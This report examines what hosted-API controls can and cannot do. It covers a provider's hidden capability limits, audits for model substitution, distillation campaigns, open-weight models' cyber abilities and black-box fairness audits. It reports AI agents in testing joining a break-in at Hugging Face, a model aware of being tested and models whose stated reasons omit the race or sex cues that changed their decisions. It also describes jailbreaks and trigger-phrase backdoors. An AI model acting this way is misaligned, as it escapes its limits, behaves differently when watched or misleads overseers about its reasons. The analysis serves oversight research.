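- *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations while it works, to push its answers in a particular direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour when they are switched on.

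Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected them to have little effect on anything else. Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests", according to a longer excerpt in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Within hours, researchers and developers objected on social media. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, pointed out that people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease also need help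 with the AI part of their work.

"Sabotage" is a strong word, but it fits the hidden limits because an engineer who gets deliberately weakened advice may spend days on it and conclude that a good idea doesn't work. After a refusal, the engineer would look for help elsewhere.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected instead that Anthropic could use its best model to build the next one while holding back everyone else, so the company in the lead would pull further ahead. His objection would apply even if the limits were visible.

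Anthropic's reasons for limiting this work were different from its reasons for hiding the limits. To explain the limits, the revised *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5 could help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. The company's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but that rule wouldn't stop people who were willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also mentioned national security. For example, Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. These reasons are plausible, but they are also convenient for Anthropic, which sells the model and competes with the developers it restricts.

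Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison also quoted. If users can see when a safeguard acts, they can try different wordings until one gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust. Making it robust takes time and leads to more false positives. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, and a hidden safeguard can be much narrower because users don't know when they have triggered it.

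Mowshowitz accepts this logic but thinks the decision was a serious mistake. If the limits affect 0.03% of requests but people worry about 3% of them, the worry does more damage than the limits. He would rather have ten times as many visible downgrades, since a user who is switched to Opus 4.8 at least knows about it. He also notes that every AI company uses training to hold its models back in ways that users can't see. That's true, but a model trained to avoid violence usually writes a recognisably tame story, while slightly worse advice about training infrastructure is much harder to recognise.

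Anthropic apologised on Wednesday, the day after the release, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. On Thursday, it published a revised system card with a list of the changes. The revised card omits the original description of the limits but keeps a passage about how they were developed. Early prototypes made Claude's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that Anthropic describes as apparent distress. The company says the version it launched didn't have this effect, but nobody outside the company could verify that.

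The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, so it did not address Howard's objection. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether, but the company has extended it to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and passes flagged requests about advanced AI development to Opus 5. The answer shows the name of the model that wrote it.

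### Comparing answers from two sources

A label helps only if it is true. An auditor can check whether an API serves the model it names by sending the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference source known to have the genuine model, then comparing the answers. Single answers prove little because a language model picks its words partly at random.

Suppose an auditor asks the reference and the API 20 times each to pick a number from one to ten. The reference answers "seven" 16 times and the API does so six times. To check whether this could be luck, the auditor shuffles the 40 answers together, splits them into two piles of 20, and repeats this many times. Only about four splits in 1,000 produce a gap at least that large, so the two sources are very probably different.

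Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. It also works on whole sentences if the auditor has a way to score how similar two answers are. One common measure of the gap is

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

where A and B are the two sets of answers. If both came from the same model, an answer from A resembles those in B about as much as it resembles others in A, and D is close to zero. The auditor again shuffles the answers to see how large D gets by chance.

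*Model Equality Testing* (2024) showed that several kinds of API audit could take this form, and compared possible tests. The paper also came with a million answers from five models, including quantised versions, versions that leave a hidden statistical mark in their text, and versions served through APIs. Anyone designing a new test can use these answers to measure how often it detects a known alteration.

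Such a test can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm about an honest API, and auditors often set that risk at 5%. It can also miss a real change, and this risk depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. If the auditor only marks answers right or wrong, the number needed from each source is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the change. If a model's score falls from 80% to 77%, the auditor needs about 2,900 answers from each source. A programmer who uses the model all day might sense a fall of that size but would find it very hard to prove. Tests that compare the full text can need fewer answers, because two models with the same score may still word things differently.

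A more recent audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), examined *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors used LLMmap, a tool that treats a model's answers as a kind of fingerprint, to measure how far the services' answers were from those of the models they claimed to offer. They also ran Model Equality Testing, with the risk of a false alarm set at 5%, on eight model configurations from three services. The questions for this second check came from two tests of mathematics and science and two collections of harmful requests.

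The two methods broadly agreed. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed detectably from the official models' answers on the mathematics and the science questions. Differing on both sets matters because an auditor who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. If every service were honest, 32 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would still have an 81% chance of producing at least one. The same honest model would have only a one in 400 chance of failing two particular tests.

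A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The service may have substituted a cheaper model, added an instruction or used different settings. *Real Money, Fake Models* points out that passing doesn't prove honesty either, because the test covers only the questions the auditor asked. A dishonest service could also recognise common test questions and send those to the real model.

### What to compare a closed model with

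These tests are most useful when the developer has published the weights. An auditor can then run the model with known settings and compare its answers with those from any company that sells access to it. If the answers don't match, the auditor can run versions that are likely to explain the difference, such as a quantised copy, and see which one matches the API.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its GPT-5 API against a trusted copy of the model. The shadow API audit used OpenAI's official API as its reference, which is reasonable for catching a dishonest reseller. But if OpenAI itself had switched to a cheaper variant, the reference would have changed too, and a reseller who relayed the official answers would still have passed the audit.

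A customer can check whether the official API has changed by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the answers. This can show that something changed on a particular date, but not whether the provider altered the weights, a filter or a server. It can't reveal a limit that was there from the first day, because the customer has no earlier answers without that limit to compare.

Fable 5's hidden limits were there from the first day, but they affected only 0.03% of requests. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 74% chance of containing none that the limits affected. An auditor could have concentrated on AI development, but would have needed a reason to suspect that subject and an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Critics found out on the first day only because Anthropic had described the limits in its system card.

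## Which harms can API control not prevent?

A provider's controls cover only the requests that customers send to its servers, and they work only when filters or staff recognise the harm. Someone who wants to misuse AI may get past the filters, copy the model's abilities, use another customer's account, steal the weights or download a different model. The developer's own AI agents can also do damage with no customer involved. Better API controls would help a good deal with only some of these problems, and would not help with the rest.

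### Requests the controls miss

Determined users have sometimes got past filters, including ones that had withstood long paid tests. People can also divide harmful work among requests, accounts or providers, so nobody sees enough of it to become suspicious.

Stronger classifiers and records that link accounts make API misuse harder, but they cannot detect a step that an attacker carries out with an open-weight model on a private computer.

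### Copying a model through its answers

A company that withholds its weights still sells its model's answers, and a rival can learn from those. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model, called the student, to give similar ones. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here *xᵢ* is one of N prompts, *yᵢ* is the strong model's answer to it, and *p* is the probability that the student gives that answer. Developers routinely train students on their own models' answers to make smaller and cheaper versions. The student doesn't receive the original weights and may be worse at anything the prompts didn't cover, but it can learn skills such as coding for much less than they cost to develop. It probably won't learn the safeguards, because a collection of coding answers contains few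 refusals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together, these average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a modest limit on each account might not have stopped them. To detect the activity, Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

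By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That is about nine times the February total for three companies combined. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

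IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai, one of the companies Anthropic named later, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

Anthropic's February post describes the evidence but doesn't include the logs. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of US limits on chip exports. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made similar accusations against six firms, including all three from the February post, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This makes the general claim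 more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' own records.

### The cost of the countermeasures

Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation, stricter checks on new accounts and faster bans. In October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Most of the effort went into protecting what distillers want most, Claude's reasoning, which is the text it writes before its final answer. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in under two hours.

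A fall of that size would matter, but 10% of a campaign as large as Alibaba's would still be about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the claimed reduction is Anthropic's own figure, that nobody has audited it, and that the distillers may have gone to other providers. There are signs that they did. IBTimes UK relays an unverified report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of that campaign to Moonshot.

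Honest customers bear part of the cost:

- Some developers had to rewrite the software that connects their products to Claude. Anthropic offers a temporary workaround, but it can greatly increase the amount of text the model produces, and customers pay for that text.
- The new filters wrongly block legitimate requests in less than 0.1% of cases, by Anthropic's count, and customers may be charged for them.
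- Students, security researchers and start-ups face stricter checks because distillers had often abused the programmes meant for them.

Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. It expects distillers to keep looking for ways around its defences, and expects to keep responding, indefinitely. It admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

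API controls can make distillation slower and more expensive, especially if all the leading providers tighten them together. But they can't eliminate it, because answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful for training another model.

### Other people's accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers bought access from resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. CNN Chile reports that the operators also used false identities and stolen payment details.

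When a reseller forwards requests, the provider can read them but can't tell who sent them. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's. According to Anthropic, one of those customers was apparently affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted to analyse video surveillance of a particular person. Moonshot's ordinary customers also had reason to object, because their text was going to an American company they had never dealt with.

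Better API controls can do more about stolen access than about most of these problems. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme already requires individuals to use physical security keys. These protect people's accounts but not an API key stored in a firm's software, because the software has to work with nobody present. For API keys, a provider can accept requests only from listed internet addresses, replace keys often and warn the customer when use suddenly rises. None of these measures helps if the account holder is reselling access.

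### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the API, so its filters, logs and bans no longer apply. Preventing theft requires computer security, which means giving fewer staff access to the weights, encrypting them in storage and limiting how fast data can leave the servers.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers helps protect a model's weights from theft because the file is large. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, copying would take more than 11 days, which gives staff a decent chance of noticing. The model's ordinary answers are short text and need very little bandwidth.

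Hosting a model behind an API keeps its weights in fewer places than publishing them would, but they can still be stolen. The more valuable a closed model becomes, the more a government or criminal group will spend to steal it.

### Open-weight substitutes

If a provider refuses a user, the user can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The refusal achieves less when the best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones.

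Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day of the first five months of 2026 and looked for the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They then averaged the time since those dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier and later findings.

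Two government bodies test models' hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models short security tasks and has them attack simulated networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the newest figure for how far open-weight models lag, using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.

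| Published | Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General ability, from January 2026 | About 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months in general, 4 in cybersecurity |
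| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The rise between July and October doesn't prove that the gap in cybersecurity is widening again, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. Edwards and Emberson also think their figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

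A single test can make the gap look much smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners but later published the weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

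Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models of similar ability, though DeepSeek's model did less well on these long attacks. The open-weight models' safeguards largely failed to hinder AISI's tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks but did them when asked again. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, but it helped with them without objecting.

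A developer's API controls can't prevent misuse of another developer's open-weight model. At most, they can hinder the distillation that may help such models catch up. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills while developing GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. The safeguards seem to have protected Fable 5, but GLM-5.3 still became the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

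### What a delay of half a year buys

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported in December that GPT-6 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, one with Astra's abilities could be available to anyone by the spring of 2027.

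Defenders can use those months to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. In an invented example, they need one month to find and fix a flaw, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the update every *h* months. If attackers get a comparable model after *T* months, the share of computers still vulnerable is

S = 2^(−(T − 1)/h)

| | Half update every month | Half update every six months |
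|---|---|---|
| Attackers wait 4 months | 13% still vulnerable | 71% still vulnerable |
| Attackers wait 6 months | 3% still vulnerable | 56% still vulnerable |

The delay greatly helps people whose browsers update automatically, but it does little for a hospital whose staff are afraid to restart its machines. It does not help with flaws that defenders never find. The example also assumes that attackers learn nothing from the fix, which is too optimistic. Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). So a head start that produces more fixes can increase the danger for people who install them late.

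Some evidence suggests that selected defenders use the time. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study of 13 large companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. After they received Claude Mythos Preview, they disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the study's comparison group of 267 Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms, which seem a fairer comparison. Anthropic had chosen the 13 companies, and the flaws they disclosed weren't necessarily repaired.

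As long as the lag lasts, defenders with early access to each new closed model could stay about six months ahead. But any dangerous ability eventually becomes available without safeguards, so the delay helps most against threats that people can deal with quickly. It helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment can take years to develop and distribute, though governments could use the time to tighten checks on DNA orders. AISI cautions that its lag figures apply only to cybersecurity.

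### The developer's own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. During the testing, agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Controls on customers did not apply to this attack, because there was no customer to identify or ban and no outsider had asked for it. Developers also use models before release and may switch off the filters during tests to find out what a model can do. They could send internal requests through the same classifiers and logs as customer requests, which might expose an agent that was getting out of control. But they mainly need test systems that agents can't escape from, people or software that can stop an agent quickly, and outside checks on whether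 these safeguards work.

Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that ransomware gangs change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt. Both may be right, since most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has to set up such a defence quickly.

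### More trouble for attackers, or mostly for customers?

Supporters of API control can point to Z.ai's retreat from Fable 5 and to the many hours attackers need to find a universal jailbreak. Attackers who settle for an open-weight model get one that is months behind. Some attackers will give up or make mistakes, and providers catch others when they return to a hosted model.

One argument against API control is that serious attackers can switch to other models, but honest customers often have no alternative. A biologist may lose access to the best model and a security tester may have to hand over a passport, while a criminal can download DeepSeek. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that Vals, a testing company, had models try to break into simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol with OpenAI's restricted Daybreak access completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can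 download completed 73%. An attacker completely blocked from the OpenAI model could have used the DeepSeek model instead, with a completion rate only about eight percentage points lower. In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. The gap would probably be wider for Astra.

Whether blocking an ability on a hosted model prevents harm depends on which other models have it. If a downloadable model can already do the job, the block mostly inconveniences customers, although it may still stop people who lack the skill to run a model themselves. If only the newest closed models can do it, the block may prevent harm until open models catch up. A provider should therefore review its restrictions whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and drop any that no longer limit what people can do.

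Events in the autumn of 2026 haven't settled the argument over open models and cyber risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had been released in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without an obvious disaster. A wave of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. The number of disclosed flaws can't settle who was right, because it rises when defenders do their job well. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but one case isn't enough to judge how common this is.

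To gather better evidence, investigators could first record which model attackers used, whether a provider had refused them beforehand, and whether the attack succeeded. If most attackers who lose a hosted account carry on just as effectively with an open-weight model, the controls achieve little. Researchers could also run an experiment on simulated networks, giving one group of skilled testers an unrestricted closed model and another the filtered version plus the best open-weight model, which is what a real attacker has. If the second group did nearly as well for the same money, the filters would be hard to justify for that kind of attack. They could then give both groups ordinary defensive work and measure how much the filters slow it down.

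## Why do outsiders struggle to explain a model's decisions through an API?

An API returns an answer but not the computation that produced it. Customers can change a request, repeat it or ask the model for its reasons, which gives them some evidence but doesn't show what caused a particular answer. Providers withhold information that would help, but even with the weights, nobody yet knows how to read a large model's computation in full.

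Suppose a firm uses an API to screen applications for an IT support job. Its software sends each CV and the job description to a hosted model and asks whether to interview the applicant. For one applicant, the model answers "no" and adds that she lacks experience with cloud systems. She asks the firm why it rejected her. The firm can forward the model's explanation, but it doesn't know whether her lack of cloud experience was the actual reason for the model's answer.

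### Four kinds of access

How much anyone can find out depends on what they can get at. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any requests the tester sends | Sets of test questions; attempts to provoke bad answers, by hand or by automated trial and error |
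| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Also attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and activations | Also attacks that calculate which change to the input will have most effect, study of the model's internals, and further training to look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks on the data and methods; better-aimed tests, if the tester can also use the model |

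Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, since a tester might get the documents without the model or the model without the documents.

The firm has black-box access, or grey-box access if its provider returns probabilities. The applicant has even less access, because she can't send the model any requests and has never seen the instructions that went with her CV.

### The case against relying on black-box tests

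Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders can test only a tiny fraction of the possible requests to a model. Testers must therefore guess which requests matter, and they easily miss rare failures, such as those set off by a trigger phrase planted in the training data. Their results also depend on the questions they choose, and a developer who knows those questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

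Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a model sits behind filters, they see only what the two produce together. When they find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it. The developer can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may not remove the cause.

White-box access helps with several of these problems. For example, a tester might worry that a model flatters people by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the tester can only try many conversations and look for flattery. White-box access lets the tester check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use the activations to tell the two groups apart, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently. A tester who can train the model further can also look for abilities that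 safety training has hidden but not removed.

Documents can reveal things that neither the answers nor the weights would. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, a formula that ranked posts in its News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula early on might at least have asked about the weighting.

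Cen and Alur still defend black-box tests as the minimum that every auditor should have. Training data and code show how a developer built a system, but they can produce models that behave quite differently, so only tests on the finished model give direct evidence about what it does. In their analogy, black-box access lets an auditor crash-test the car, and access to the weights also lets the auditor inspect every component.

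They also see practical advantages in black-box tests, which reveal few trade secrets. Auditors can run them before release, on situations that haven't happened yet, and can reuse them when the developer changes the design. Such tests also suit AI better than they suit people. An auditor can have a model judge the same CV a thousand times with a different name each time. To test human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them hundreds of invented applications, and the recruiters could behave better than usual because they knew about the test.

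Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law, in force since 2023, that lets employers use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Because the audit measures the tool's results, not its reasoning, Cen and Alur think black-box access is probably enough, provided the auditor knows what kinds of people apply.

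How much more information an auditor needs depends partly on who has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a tool is fair until an auditor shows otherwise, an employer has a strong incentive to hand over as little data as possible, whereas if the law presumes the tool is unfair, the employer has to produce the evidence. New York's rules require "statistically significant" results without saying which presumption applies. The presumption matters because a significant result can be evidence of bias, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the tool is fair.

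The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and don't necessarily show whether a model made a mistake in a particular case, such as the rejected applicant's.

### Changing one line of the application

The firm can resend her application with one detail changed. If adding a cloud certificate turns the "no" into a "yes", the certificate would have made a difference. But changing her first name or removing a two-year gap between jobs might do the same. The firm ends up with a list of changes that would have helped her, limited to those somebody thought of trying.

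A change can also carry more information than the tester intended. A different first name may suggest a different age or social class as well as a different sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the method and checks for this problem. A language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. Software then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the model under test judges both. A second language model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.

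Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications. Five favoured women and five favoured applicants whose applications suggested they were Black, usually by about 3 to 5 percentage points. These figures cover only attributes that the models rarely gave as a reason for their decisions.

An invented example shows how such a test works and why it doesn't answer the applicant. The firm sends 1,000 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model gives both versions the same answer in 840 cases. In 100 cases only the woman gets an interview, and in 60 only the man does. The 840 matching pairs say nothing about bias, so the test compares the other two numbers:

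(100 − 60)² ÷ (100 + 60) = 10

If the name made no difference, a result this large would occur by chance fewer than two times in 1,000. The firm can therefore be confident that the model favours women by about four percentage points.

Now suppose a rejected man is one of the 100, so his application would have succeeded under a woman's name. Another 60 decisions changed in the other direction, so many of these changes probably have nothing to do with a preference for women. If such accidents are equally common in both directions, they also account for about 60 of the 100. The firm therefore has good evidence of bias across its applicants, but fairly weak evidence that this man lost the interview because of his sex.

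Even if changing the name on a CV reliably changes the model's decision, outsiders still don't know why. The model might prefer women, or a woman's name might make some other part of the CV seem more unusual. Arcuschin and colleagues say that black-box tests alone can't distinguish between such explanations.

### Sending the same application again

The firm can also resend the application unchanged, since a model's answers vary from one request to the next. If the model answers "no" 14 times out of 20, the true rate of "no" answers is probably between 48% and 85%, so the applicant was a borderline case and partly unlucky. That is worth telling her, but it doesn't explain why her application was borderline.

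Many firms set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so they will get the same answer every time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in anonymised CVs, used this setting and found very little variation between repeated runs. But the setting hides how close a decision was. At zero temperature, a model that gives "no" a probability of 51% will say "no" almost every time, just as it would at 99%. With grey-box access, the firm could read the probabilities from a single request.

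Repetition is more informative when testers can see the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that many models write before the final answer. They can cut the text off at a chosen sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often it answers "yes". *Thought Branches* (2025) applied this to CVs for an IT job. One of the sentences that most favoured the candidate was "But the question is whether to interview", perhaps because it made clear that the model wasn't making the final hiring decision. Sentences calling a candidate overqualified pushed the answer strongly towards "no", and irrelevant facts, such as that the candidate spoke English and Spanish, had the same effect.

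In Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The two studies may have used different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But a tester who has measured the effect of a fact in the application can't assume that a sentence about that fact in the model's reasoning has the same effect.

### What 10,000 successful tests can miss

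Before it used the model at all, the firm might have tested it on a large random sample of applications and found nothing wrong. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher, a sample of that size would have contained at least one failure at least 95% of the time. Here is what that leaves open for a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day:

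| Tests without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures still possible per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true number could be zero. But 10,000 clean tests, which sounds thorough, can't rule out 3,000 failures a day.

The calculation applies only to similar requests, meaning those that come from the same population as the sample. If the firm tested the model on English CVs from recent graduates, the result doesn't show how the model would treat a 60-year-old applicant whose CV is partly in Polish, or whether someone could make it fail by deliberately searching for a request that does so. More generally, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of requests can guarantee anything about a black box unless the tester makes further assumptions.

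Some models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

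Hiring decisions are also hard to test because the tester has to recognise a failure, and an unfair rejection looks exactly like a fair one. The firm could read 10,000 rejections one by one and find a plausible reason in each.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the model why it rejected her may not reveal the real reason, because a language model writes explanations the same way it writes everything else, and nothing forces them to match the computation behind the decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it mentions what caused the answer. They can test this without looking inside the model, by adding something to the input that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

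Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen 111 real CVs for IT jobs, under names that suggested different races and sexes. In a simple version of the task, a warning against discrimination removed nearly all the bias, as earlier studies had found. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the same warnings.

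Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the signs of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. By the rule of three, the true rate of mention on similar CVs could still be as high as 5%. Even at that rate, an employer who relied on reading explanations to catch discrimination would miss nearly all of these cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar pattern in loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. Two versions of one application had identical finances, but the model described the applicant's debts as too high in one and acceptable in the other. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a reader who saw only that version.

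Answers from Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, discussed applicants' backgrounds much more openly than GPT-4.1's did. One attribute related to race appeared in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary answers and 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's answers sometimes noted a loan applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant, but a tester would have to check that claim like any other.

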